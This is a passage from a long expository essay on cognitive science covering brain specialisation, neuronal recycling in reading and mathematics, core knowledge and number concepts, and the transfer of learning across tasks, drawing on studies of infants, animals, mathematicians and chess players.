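Some brain regions do appear to specialise in reasoning about a particular subject. In a 2003 brain-imaging experiment, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher had people read stories about someone with an outdated belief and stories about an outdated photograph. Both kinds of story required readers to keep track of a picture of the world that was no longer true, but a region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responded much more to the stories about beliefs. Because the logic of the problem stayed the same while its subject changed,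 the result favours a mechanism for thinking about minds.

The evidence for physical reasoning is more mixed. Kean, Fung and colleagues, in *Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations*, showed 40 people videos of unstable towers of blocks. Sometimes people judged where more of the blocks would land, and sometimes whether more were blue or yellow. The two questions were equally hard. Frontal and parietal areas responded more to the question about falling. These areas did not overlap with the language network. They did overlap with the multiple-demand network, but the detailed patterns of activity differed.

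Maione and Liu (2026), in *Distinct and shared neural resources*, looked more closely at the overlap. Their 28 participants followed dots that bounced like billiard balls or chased each other like people, and also did the grid memory task. The areas that responded more to bouncing dots than to chasing dots responded just as strongly to the extra difficulty of remembering more squares. People whose "physics" areas responded more strongly to that difficulty also remembered the squares better. But the areas most active in the memory task had no strong preference for bouncing dots. So at least some of the supposed physics regions may deal with space, or with demanding tasks in general.

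People with Williams syndrome usually pass tests of false belief but do poorly at physical reasoning. Because they also have trouble with spatial tasks and working memory, their results do not settle whether physical reasoning has its own mechanism. A small area in the left parietal lobe that helps people reason about tools may be better evidence for such a mechanism. *Shaping the physical world to our ends through the left PF technical-cognition area* found that fluid intelligence puzzles did not activate this area.

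*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) lists four human systems, for language, formal reasoning, the physical world and other minds, and reports similar divisions in language models. That is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of specialised mechanisms that Cosmides and Tooby proposed, though scanners may be too coarse to pick out small ones. It also seems too many for the Library Model, in which people think about every subject with the same machinery. Samuels could reply that the regions for minds and physics only store knowledge, and scans cannot easily rule this out. But the difference between the language and formal reasoning systems is harder to explain by knowledge, because a person needs no special facts to reason about teps.

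The evidence best supports a mixture of general systems, which break a new problem into parts and work on its abstract structure, and more specialised systems, which contribute information about people, objects and space. How the specialised regions became specialised is a separate question. A region can respond to one subject in nearly every adult because natural selection shaped it for that subject, or because nearly every adult has practised that subject for years.

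## How do old brain circuits come to read and calculate?

People have been writing for only about five thousand years, and for most of that time few of them could read, so natural selection has had too little time to build a mechanism for reading. Yet in literate people, a small patch on the underside of the left half of the brain responds more to writing than to other images. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area, and it lies in nearly the same place whichever script a person reads. A similar area responds to digits. Hannagan, Amedi and colleagues (2015), in *Origins of the specialization for letters and numbers in ventral occipitotemporal cortex*, find it puzzling that these positions vary so little when letters and digits are such recent inventions.

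So a brain region can specialise in one subject in almost every educated adult without having evolved for that subject. In 2007, the French neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed an explanation they called neuronal recycling, which consists of three claims.

1. People learn a cultural skill with circuits that already do something similar. In a passage that *A cultural side effect* quotes, Dehaene and Cohen require circuits "sufficiently close to the required function" and flexible enough to change.
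2. The circuits keep some of their old properties, which make parts of the new skill easy and other parts hard.
3. The new skill may compete with what the circuits did before.

This resembles exaptation, but it happens within one person's lifetime. Reading, for example, uses circuits for recognising objects. These circuits already identify a thing at any size or distance, so a child who knows the letter A on a page can also recognise it on a poster. Dehaene thinks people also adapted writing to suit these circuits. In Scientific American's *Your Brain on Books*, he suggests that our letters derive from shapes the visual system already used. T and L resemble the places where edges meet in ordinary scenes.

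### Why children confuse b and d

A tiger facing left is as dangerous as one facing right, so seeing an object and its mirror image as the same thing is useful. But b and d are mirror images, and so are p and q. According to *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, people at first perceive b and d as equivalent, and beginning readers have to unlearn this.

Children's confusion of b and d is weak evidence on its own for an inherited limit, because the letters also have similar sounds and rhyming names. Experiments with pictures avoid this problem. In *A cultural side effect*, adults judged whether two pictures showed the same object, whichever way it faced. Mirror reversal interfered with the judgements of people who could read, but barely affected illiterate adults when the objects were familiar. Learning to tell b from d had apparently made readers slightly worse at ignoring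 mirror reversal, which rarely matters outside writing.

Learning to read seems to weaken only a narrow range of skills. In a large study of children learning to read English, Santi and colleagues found no effect of reading on general tests of visual skill.

### Does reading displace anything?

In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil to find out what the word area does in people who cannot read. Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school. The better people read, the more strongly the area responded to strings of letters, and reading skill accounted for about 46% of the variation in this response. People who had learned as adults showed the effect too, so it does not require schooling in childhood.

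In illiterate adults, the same spot responded to faces, tools and checkerboard patterns. Its response to faces was weaker in people who could read, most clearly when Dehaene and colleagues compared the illiterate adults with readers of similar social background. They called this competition between words and faces "modest". The places that responded most to faces responded equally strongly in good and poor readers, and the response was weaker only at some distance from them.

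Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, looked for the same competition in the brains of adults in India who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. They found no reduction in the size of the areas for faces, houses or tools. Letters and faces produced more similar patterns of activity in readers than in non-readers. Falk Huettig, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* that the word area is "overlaid" on its neighbours.

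In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times, before and during their first year at school. This showed what each child's brain did before the child learned to read, which comparisons between readers and non-readers cannot show. The places that came to respond to words had earlier responded weakly to pictures, often of tools, and they kept that response. The researchers therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that children learn to read with cortex that has not yet specialised much, and that areas with established functions stay as they were.

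Marisa Nordt and her colleagues at Stanford followed children for longer, scanning them repeatedly over one to five years. Stanford News (2021) reports that the region selective for words was twice as large in teenagers as in children aged five to nine, while the region selective for limbs was half as large. *Cortical recycling in high-level visual cortex during childhood development* adds that regions selective for faces grew, whereas competition between words and faces would have shrunk them.

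The limb regions might instead have shrunk because what people look at changes with age. Eye-tracking studies show that children look more at hands and less at text than adults do. *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* considers this explanation but notes that it doesn't easily account for the greater loss on the left side of the brain, where the word area develops.

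In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, researchers randomly assigned five-year-olds to lessons in reading or spoken language, to separate the effects of reading lessons from those of growing older. The two kinds of lesson changed the children's visual responses in different ways, but there was no clear trade-off between responses to words and responses to other images. The children were only beginning to read, so a trade-off could still appear later.

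The evidence that words compete with other images for cortex is inconsistent. Responses to words seem to displace responses to faces in one study and to limbs in another, while other studies find no displacement. A researcher who compares enough kinds of image will probably find one whose response declines. The claim that reading develops in cortex already used for recognising objects has much better support, and it matters more for explaining how people learn a new domain.

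### Why is the word area always in the same place?

Many parts of the visual cortex respond to shapes, so the similarity between letters and objects does not fully explain where the letter region is. Connections to other regions may determine which of these parts handles letters. Researchers at the Paris Brain Institute traced the nerve fibres and found that the letter region has especially strong links to areas for speech, while the face region has more links to areas for emotion and social life. Hannagan and colleagues also favour an explanation based on connections, because the letter and digit areas are in the same places in blind people as in sighted people.

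*The VWFA Is the Home of Orthographic Learning* (Martin, Durisko and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the appearance of letters affects where the brain learns to read them. English readers were taught a script in which pictures of houses represented speech sounds. Houses normally activate a separate region that responds to places, but the readers learned the script in the word area. This suggests that a script's connection to language matters more than its appearance. However, these people already had a word area, so the experiment cannot show which region someone would use if houses were their first letters.

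### Can animals learn to recognise words?

If people read with old visual circuits, other primates should be able to learn part of the skill. Jonathan Grainger and colleagues tested this in 2012 by showing six baboons strings of four letters and rewarding them for correctly classifying each as an English word, such as DONE, or a non-word, such as DMET. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* reports that the baboons learned between 81 and 308 words each, in a task that also included 7,832 non-words.

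After about 60,000 trials, the baboons also classified new words and non-words better than chance, so they had not just memorised a list. They made more mistakes on non-words that looked like real words, including words with the two middle letters swapped. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* used recordings from macaques that had never learned anything about letters. Researchers could use the activity of cells in a high-level visual area to separate words from non-words about as well as the baboons did, with similar errors.

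But four pigeons given the baboons' training learned between 26 and 58 words, and did about as well as the baboons on new ones. Pigeons have no layered cortex like ours, so the skill cannot depend on a circuit that only primates have. *Are baboons learning "orthographic" representations?* argues that the baboons probably did not learn about letters. A very simple model that learned from reward and took the slant of edges as its input closely reproduced the baboons' performance.

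The animal experiments support the idea that ordinary vision can handle the first stage of reading, but they are weaker evidence that one special circuit makes this possible. None of the animals learned what the words meant or how to say them, which people do by connecting vision to language.

### From estimating to mathematics

Arithmetic also seems to build on an older ability to judge quantity. Some cells in a monkey's brain respond most to a particular number of objects. A cell that responds most to four also responds, less strongly, to three or five. The Transmitter's *Mathematical brains*, an excerpt from a book by Dehaene, reports nearly identical cells in crows and a map of quantities in the human parietal cortex. Without counting, people can see that 20 objects are more than 10, but they cannot reliably tell 13 from 14.

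According to the recycling hypothesis, people do arithmetic partly with these circuits and neighbouring ones for space. This would explain operational momentum, a bias in which people tend to estimate too high when adding and too low when subtracting. Their responses also shift to the right when they add and to the left when they subtract. According to *Evidence for a visuospatial bias in decimal number comparison*, these shifts involve a parietal region that also tracks positions when the eyes move. The bias may therefore be a limit inherited from the older circuits, like the confusion of b and d, but people could also have learned from rulers and number lines to link larger numbers with the right.

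Estimating is only one part of arithmetic. Someone who has memorized that seven times eight is 56 can give the answer without estimating. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* reviews scans in which frontal and parietal areas were more active during approximate calculation, while exact calculation relied more on other areas, including one in the left frontal lobe.

In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) asked whether research mathematics uses the same brain areas as simple sums. They scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 humanities academics, who heard statements and had four seconds to decide whether each was true, false or meaningless. Some statements were mathematical, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant", and others tested general knowledge, such as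 one about debtors in ancient Greece. The mathematicians got 63% right on mathematics and 65% on general knowledge. The humanities academics got 64% right on general knowledge but only 37% on mathematics, where guessing would give 33%.

When the mathematicians considered mathematical statements, frontal, parietal and lower temporal areas became active on both sides of the brain. These areas were much the same for algebra, analysis, topology and geometry. They overlapped with the areas that both groups used for simple subtraction and for looking at digits, but had almost no overlap with language areas. The result held after the researchers removed every statement that hinted at a number.

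The areas also overlap with much of the multiple-demand network, so the mathematicians might have been using general reasoning rather than a sense of number. Amalric and Dehaene reply that even the easiest mathematical statements produced more activity than the hardest general-knowledge ones. That makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but the statements also differed in how abstract they were. A better study would compare mathematics with equally abstract reasoning that involves neither number nor space, such as Kean and colleagues' arguments about teps. Amalric and Dehaene themselves think the network handles many kinds of abstract and novel reasoning.

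The scans also can't show how mathematicians came to use these areas. Learning arithmetic might lay the foundation for advanced mathematics, but becoming a mathematician might also change how a person does arithmetic. The neuroscientist Daniel Ansari makes this point in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* and suggests teaching advanced concepts to non-mathematicians to find out.

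### Is the cortex simply a flexible learner?

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued in 2010 that brains normally gain abilities by reusing existing circuits, in evolution as well as in education. *From Action to Cognition* calls his "massive redeployment" hypothesis possibly the most radical theory of this kind. In Anderson's view, a small circuit performs one basic operation that many abilities need, and a new ability comes mostly from connecting existing circuits in a new way. Abilities that evolved later should therefore use more widely scattered areas, because more circuits were available by then.

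Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments and found that a typical region was active in tasks from nine of eleven broad domains, which included vision, language and reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the view that each region serves one domain. But a region can contain several circuits, so activity in two tasks does not prove that the tasks share a circuit. If Anderson is right, many more skills are possible than Dehaene and Cohen's account allows, because a new skill needs a workable combination of circuits rather than one circuit that already does something similar.

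A simpler view is that the cortex learns whatever it gets enough practice at, and that the word area is always in the same place only because people have similar connections and similar schooling. A study of blind mathematicians provides some support for this view. In *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018) found that blind mathematicians use the same network as sighted ones, but also use areas normally involved in vision. The researchers suggest that this additional activity could reflect either mental imagery or a more radical change in what the visual cortex does.

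Age seems to limit this flexibility. Srihasam, Mandeville and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral and anatomical consequences of early versus late symbol training in macaques*, trained monkeys to recognise symbols. Only the monkeys that started young developed specialised regions for the symbols, and they recognised them more fluently than those that started as adults. The human adults who learned to read late gained a response in the word area, but they also used a broader set of visual areas than people who had learned at school.

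Mirror confusion fits both views. A flexible learner that had spent its first years seeing cups and animals from both sides would also come to treat mirror images as equivalent, and would then have trouble telling b from d. The two views therefore differ less than they seem to. Both hold that people start learning a new skill with what their brains can already do, and recycling requires only that the circuits already have a function by then, whether inborn or learned in infancy.

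### Which new skills can people master?

Dehaene argues in Scientific American's *The Brain and the Written Word* that the brain "places strong limits" on the cultural forms people can learn. If so, people should learn a skill most easily when existing circuits do something similar, and should make the same kinds of mistakes in every culture. They should also have simplified or dropped any invention, such as a script or notation, that was too hard for most learners, which would make the skills we see around us a biased sample.

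Graphs are a recent example. When people fit a line to a scatterplot by eye, they tend to make it too steep, apparently because they look for the long axis of the cloud of points, as they would with an object. *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* treats this bias as a possible sign of recycling. A referee of the paper objected that a useful hypothesis should allow for some cultural inventions that do not depend on recycling. The paper's reply is that there can be none, because every cultural invention goes beyond what evolution supplied and people have to learn it with brain areas that had other uses.

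Given that reply, finding another skill that people have mastered can't test the general claim. The hypothesis can still fail in its details, for example if readers of different scripts used quite different brain areas. Its main weakness is that nobody has an independent measure of how close an old function must be to a new one, so it is hard to say beforehand that people could learn topology but not some other subject.

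The similarity between a circuit's old function and its new one also explains only part of the learning. A circuit that cannot tell 13 from 14 may help a child understand that one number is larger than another, but it cannot supply the idea of exactly 13. Children acquire that idea with the help of number words.

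## How do people form concepts that no inborn system supplies?

Most schoolchildren know that 14 is exactly one more than 13, which they could not learn by estimating alone. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks that children build such ideas by learning a language, which lets them combine a few inborn systems that other animals seem to share.

### What babies know

Spelke calls the inborn systems core knowledge. *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) described four, for objects, agents, numbers and geometrical forms, and suggested a fifth. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024), a summary of Spelke's 2022 book, lists six: places, objects, number, geometry, agents and social beings. An agent is anything that moves itself towards a goal, and a social being is one that shares attention and feelings with others. Each system works automatically, and people are rarely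 aware of it. The object system, for example, represents things as solid and as moving along unbroken paths.

Babies look longer at things that seem new to them. Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod with its middle hidden behind a block. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers took the block away to show either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. Infants who had seen the ends of the rod move together looked longer at the two pieces, so they had apparently perceived a single rod behind the block. Infants who had seen the rod standing still looked equally long at both.

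Experiments with animals help show which abilities are inborn, because researchers can control everything an animal sees. Newly hatched chicks, for example, treat a partly hidden moving object as whole. Infants' looking times are a fairly indirect measure, and Spelke notes that some results about continuous motion failed to replicate when infants watched videos instead of real objects. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, argue that Spelke's six systems are too few to explain which concepts are inborn.

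The systems also have odd gaps. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a shoe coming out in turn from opposite sides of a screen. When the screen was removed, the infants were no more surprised to see one object than two, although other measures showed that they had noticed the difference between the duck and the shoe. They tracked objects by their movement rather than their appearance.

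In later studies, the words infants heard changed how many objects they expected. At about nine months, they expected two objects if a voice said "Look, a truck" and then "Look, a duck", but not if it said "Look, a toy" both times. Spelke sees this as an early sign of how language helps people form concepts. A language has words for places, colours, objects and people, and its grammar can combine them even when they relate to different core systems. For example, "left of the blue wall" combines a direction with a colour, which she argues the core system for places cannot do by itself.

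Spelke also thinks that the systems for agents and social beings compete for attention, which would explain why infants don't understand somebody offering them a toy until about ten months. That age is awkward for her proposal that language combines the systems, since infants don't confidently know common words until about 14 months. Spelke replies that by nine months they probably take "Look, a duck" as an invitation to share an experience, but she accepts that the question is open. Krøjgaard, Sonne and Kingo (2024), in *More than language is needed to represent and combine different core knowledge*, doubt that language combines the systems.

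### The blue wall

The best-known evidence for Spelke's proposal began with an experiment on rats that Ken Cheng published in 1986. Cheng let rats find food in one corner of a rectangular box, took them out, disoriented them and put them back. Diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle have the same shape, for example with a long wall on the left and a short one on the right. The rats searched the correct corner and the opposite one equally often, even though the two corners differed in smell and brightness.

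Hermer and Spelke (1996) found the same in children of 18 to 24 months. In a small white room with one blue wall, a parent covered each child's eyes and turned the child around. The children then searched the correct corner and the opposite corner equally often, as if the wall were not blue. They could use colours and landmarks when they had not lost their bearings. Adults in the same room went to the correct corner.

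*Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson, 1999) tested whether adults do this with language. Sixteen students watched an experimenter hide some keys, turned around at least ten times with their eyes closed, and then pointed to where they thought the keys were. When they also had to repeat recorded newspaper articles word by word, they chose the two matching corners about equally, as the toddlers did.

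Any distracting task might have had this effect, so another group clapped along to a constantly changing rhythm. On a separate visual task, clapping was at least as distracting as repeating speech, but the clappers still mostly found the correct corner. In a third experiment, the object was directly behind the blue wall or the white one, so people could find it by colour alone. Most people who were repeating speech now chose the correct wall. They had noticed the colour, but seemed to have difficulty combining it with the shape of the room.

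Five- to seven-year-olds who used "left" and "right" when describing locations were better at finding an object to one side of a coloured wall. Age, vocabulary and non-verbal IQ did not predict success.

### Can people combine the cues without language?

Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, list chicks, pigeons, fish and monkeys that can use a coloured wall or other landmark together with the shape of an enclosure. Defenders of the language account reply that researchers usually train animals for a long time first. But training does not explain why children of 17 to 24 months, in an experiment by Amy Learmonth and colleagues, used the landmark once the room was four times as large. Language does not explain the change either, because enlarging the room would not have taught the children words such as "left".

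Ratliff and Newcombe also repeated the experiment with adults. The original instructions had told people only that something would happen and they should try to notice it. With those instructions, students who were repeating speech found the correct corner about 67% of the time, less often than when they were silent. With clear instructions and one practice trial, they found it more than 80% of the time, and repeating speech made no reliable difference. Other students had to picture a block letter and classify its corners while they searched. They were right only about half the time, no better than people in an all-white room.

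The letter task required people to say "yes" and "no" aloud, and it may have been harder, so it does not prove that a spatial process combines the two cues. The effect of clear instructions is stronger evidence against the claim that combining them requires language, because those students were repeating just as much speech. Ratliff and Newcombe (2008), in *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?*, also found that neither task stopped adults from using the coloured wall in a larger room. They propose that people and animals use both kinds of cue and weight each by how reliable and noticeable it is.

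*In defense of language-independent flexibility* (Duval, 2024) points to further evidence from place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. After a rat has lost its bearings, the firing of these cells can align with a coloured card on the wall if the rat has previously seen the card stay put. The card alone would only narrow the rat's position to an arc around the card. To identify a single spot, the rat's brain must combine the card with the shape of the enclosure, which it does without language.

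This may also explain why Cheng's rats ignored the landmarks. The rats were disoriented before every visit, so they had no chance to learn that the landmarks stayed in one place. Spelke objects that a rat may see a card as part of the wall's shape, but Duval replies that rats would then use the card without first learning that it was stable. Peter Carruthers, who had helped develop the argument from the blue wall, had rejected it by 2012.

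So language is not necessary for combining a colour with a direction. It may still help people notice which combination matters. That would explain why repeating speech impaired the performance of people who did not know the task. Number is a better test of Spelke's idea, because no animal is known to form the concept of exactly 13 without training.

### From estimating to counting

Infants have two ways of dealing with quantity. The first is the approximate number system, whose accuracy depends on the ratio between two quantities. Newborns who hear a series of syllables look longer at a picture with the same number of objects when the numbers being compared are 4 and 12, but not when they are 4 and 8. By six months they can tell 8 from 16. If ten objects go behind a screen and five come out, infants look longer when the screen is lifted to show ten objects than when it is lifted to show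 five.

The second is the object system, which can track about three or four objects at once. It distinguishes two objects from three exactly, because it tracks each one, but it has no symbol for "three". Adults still have both systems. Daniel Hyde and Spelke recorded electrical activity from the scalps of adults looking at dots. One response grew as the number of dots rose from 1 to 3, but not as it rose from 8 to 24. Infants showed the same pattern.

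Neither system can represent exactly seven. The approximate system confuses seven with eight, and the object system runs out before it gets there. Carey's explanation of how children get further, which she calls bootstrapping, goes roughly like this:

1. A toddler memorises "one, two, three, four, five" as a kind of rhyme, without knowing what the words mean.
2. She learns that "one" goes with a single object. Some months later she learns "two", and then "three", by linking each word to a set small enough for the object system.
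3. She notices that moving to the next word in the rhyme goes with adding one object.
4. She concludes that this holds for the rest of the list, so "seven" must mean one more than "six".

The usual test is to ask a child for a certain number of objects. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* (Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2022) reports that children in industrialised countries typically pass by age four. Children of the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon, pass much later, and they also memorise the counting list later. This fits Carey's account, though late schooling could delay both.

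The final step may be less sudden than Carey suggests. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson and colleagues found that many children who could count out any number they were asked for still did not know that adding one to a box of five objects makes six rather than seven. These children seemed to have learned a procedure before they understood why it works. In *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (2017), Spelke gives counting a smaller role than Carey does and thinks children get the idea of number mainly from the grammar of ordinary phrases such as "two dogs".

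### Does bootstrapping assume what it explains?

Lance Rips and two colleagues argued in 2006 that step 4 only works for a child who already has the concept. A child who understands "one", "two" and "three" has seen no evidence that numbers don't start over like the hours on a clock, where one follows twelve. If they did, "one" would be the right word for a set of 13. To rule this out, she would have to know that each number is followed by a new one and that the series never loops back. But these facts define the counting numbers, and they are what she was supposed to be learning.

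Defenders of Carey reply that all learning from examples has this problem. A child who has seen three dogs bark doesn't consider the possibility that dogs will stop barking on some future date, though her evidence doesn't rule it out. Learners prefer simple rules, and "the next word means one more" is simpler than a rule with a loop in it.

Steven Piantadosi and colleagues showed in 2012 that a computer program could learn this way. They gave it sets of objects labelled with number words. It first learned the words for the smallest sets one at a time, then moved to a rule that covered the whole list. But the researchers had built in the abilities to pick out a single object, take one away from a set, find the next word in the list and apply a procedure to its own result.

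The program shows that a learner can learn to count without starting with the numbers. But the learner needs some quite powerful general abilities, and Carey's account does not explain where children get them. Rips's objection is strongest against the claim that children learn from the list that numbers go on forever. A child can use the list to count exactly seven cups without having any opinion about whether there is a largest number.

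### People with few number words

If children need a counting list to think about exact numbers, adults without one should have trouble with those above three or four. The Pirahã of Brazil have words for roughly one, roughly two and many. Peter Gordon asked Pirahã speakers to match sets of objects and concluded that they did not represent exact quantities above three, according to *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026).

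In 2008, Michael Frank and colleagues found instead that Pirahã participants could match a row of objects exactly while it stayed in view, and made mistakes mainly when they had to remember it. This suggests that number words help people remember exact quantities, rather than giving them the idea of exact quantity. But Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later found that people in another village made errors even when the objects were visible, and pointed out that people in the village Frank's team studied had been taught some number words.

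The Mundurukú, also in Brazil, have expressions for numbers up to about five and use them loosely. They compare large quantities well, but on tasks that require an exact answer, they do worse as the numbers grow.

These peoples differ from city-dwellers in many ways besides vocabulary, and they may rarely need exact numbers. Deaf adults in Nicaragua who never learned a sign language help to separate the two explanations. They communicate with their own gestures, known as homesign. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four of them in 2011, all of whom had jobs, used money and lived among people who count. They held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, but above three the number of fingers was often slightly wrong. They also could not reliably match larger sets, though hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school could. Living with people who count and having fingers to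 use as symbols are evidently not enough to give someone exact large numbers. The homesigners did not treat their fingers as a fixed list to go through in order.

In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) avoided comparing cultures by testing 30 adults from one group, the Tsimane'. The Tsimane' language has words for large numbers, but some adults can count only to about 20 and others to 40 or more. As the sets in a matching task grew, each person switched from exact answers to estimates at a set size within the range they could count. People who handle exact quantities more often may learn more number words, which could partly explain the link. But practice alone would not explain why nobody's exact answers extended past the number words they knew.

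However, Brian Butterworth and colleagues found that Australian Aboriginal children whose languages have few number words did about as well on exact-number tasks as Aboriginal children who spoke English. Researchers can also undercount a language's number words. An earlier description of Awetý, spoken in Brazil, listed five or ten, but da Silva Sinha and colleagues documented 20. The 12 Awetý speakers they tested matched 12 Portuguese speakers on tasks that needed no words, but the tasks stopped at 20, so they do not show how Awetý speakers handle quantities beyond their documented number words.

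### Learning a concept and using it

S.A. and G.S. found rules about lists of numbers despite severe aphasia, but both had learned to count long before their injuries. As with logic, people may need language to acquire the idea of exact number but not to use it once they have it.

Even with this distinction, the original argument from the blue wall conflicts with evidence from aphasia. The argument was that adults put the colour and the direction into words each time they search. If so, aphasia should make adults search like toddlers. But Jackie Bek and colleagues reported in 2010 that people with severe aphasia could still combine a landmark with the shape of a room.

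The distinction fits number better, although people often keep using words. English speakers who have to repeat speech continuously start to estimate in some tasks where they would normally count. But people can also use symbols other than words. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, gives the example of an abacus, where patterns of counters represent very large numbers. Written digits also represent numbers without words, which may be how three men who had lost most of their grammar could still do sums on paper.

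Speech may therefore be only the usual way of getting an ordered set of symbols, and a child who learned the abacus first might learn exact numbers from it instead. People also have to invent or borrow such symbols. According to *Making up numbers in Pano languages*, most languages of this Amazonian family had settled words only for "one" and "two", but speakers have begun to make up longer expressions and borrow Spanish numerals as trade and contact with outsiders have increased.

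## Do skills learned in one field carry over to another?

A child who has learned to count cups can also count days or cousins, because the procedure is the same. Many nineteenth-century schoolmasters expected much wider benefits from Latin and geometry, which they defended as strengthening memory, attention and reasoning for every other purpose. The American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice has such general effects.

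### Shared elements

They measured people's skill at one task, had them practise a similar task until they improved, and then measured the first skill again. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. In another, people guessed the areas of paper rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. Their guesses for rectangles became much more accurate, but their guesses for other shapes improved less. Accuracy could differ even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and only 3.1 for an area of 42, and such jumps were more common than chance would explain.

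Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only where two tasks share identical elements. For example, someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can compare a triangle with it, and someone who has learned that her guesses are usually too low can raise them for any shape.

This theory explains why near transfer is common and far transfer is rare. But an element can be a fact, an image or a habit, so once two skills turn out to be related, researchers can nearly always find something they share. To test the theory properly, they need to know beforehand what a skill consists of, and they have come closest to this with chess.

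### What a chess master has learned

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces in the right place, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the same pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

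So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each group as one item. If people can hold about five items in mind, a player who remembers more than 20 pieces must be storing four or five pieces in each chunk. The players' timing supported this idea, since they put down a few related pieces in quick succession, then paused for two seconds or more before the next few.

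The earlier result for random boards came from only three players and was slightly wrong. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) found that the strongest players remembered random boards better than the weakest in 12 of 13 comparisons. The advantage was small. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players by their results, recalled about one more piece from a random board and five more from a real one. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found a similar advantage in other fields, including music and programming. The correlation between expertise and memory for random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after adjusting for unpublished studies with weak results.

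Chunking can explain this exception, because a random board will contain a few familiar patterns by chance, and a master knows more patterns than a weaker player. The usual estimate is about 50,000. Most of these patterns are useful only for chess, so they could do little to help anyone with algebra. They also seem to be tied to particular squares, since players remember a real position less well when it is mirrored.

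### Seventy digits and six consonants

In the late 1970s, William Chase and Anders Ericsson studied how a student named Steve Faloon learned to remember long strings of digits. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson describes him as a very typical undergraduate. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and Faloon repeated them in order. The next string was one digit longer if he got them all right and one digit shorter if he made a mistake.

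*A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reports that Faloon began with a span of seven digits, about average, and reached 70 after 18 months and some 200 hours of practice. He was a good long-distance runner, and on the fifth day he began to turn groups of digits into running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When digits did not make a plausible time, he used ages or dates, so 893 became 89.3, the age of a very old man.

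This trick alone would have taken Faloon only to about 28 digits, or seven groups of four. To get further, he decided in advance how to divide each string into groups and combine the groups into larger sets. Another volunteer turned digits into dates and times of day but never planned her groups, and she got stuck at about 18 digits. The researchers taught Faloon's whole system to a second runner, who improved faster than Faloon had.

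After Faloon had practiced for three months, the researchers tested him on letters instead of digits, and his span dropped to about six consonants. That was only one session, but other evidence also suggests that his short-term memory had not grown. For example, he never made a group of more than five digits. He had learned to store digits in long-term memory by treating them as running times, which he could not do with consonants.

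Faloon's story also includes a successful transfer, since his knowledge of running helped him remember random numbers. This fits the theory of shared elements because race times are made of digits, though running and memory tests otherwise seem to have little in common. Faloon had to notice the connection first, which he did on the fifth day.

### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied how people notice connections between problems, using a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

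Before seeing the puzzle, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress but cannot send his whole army down any one road. He divides it into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. Typical results in these experiments and others Gick and Holyoak published in 1983 were roughly as follows.

| What students received | Found the solution |
|---|---|
| The puzzle alone | 10% |
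| The story, then the puzzle | 30% |
| The story, then the puzzle, with a hint to use the story | 75% |

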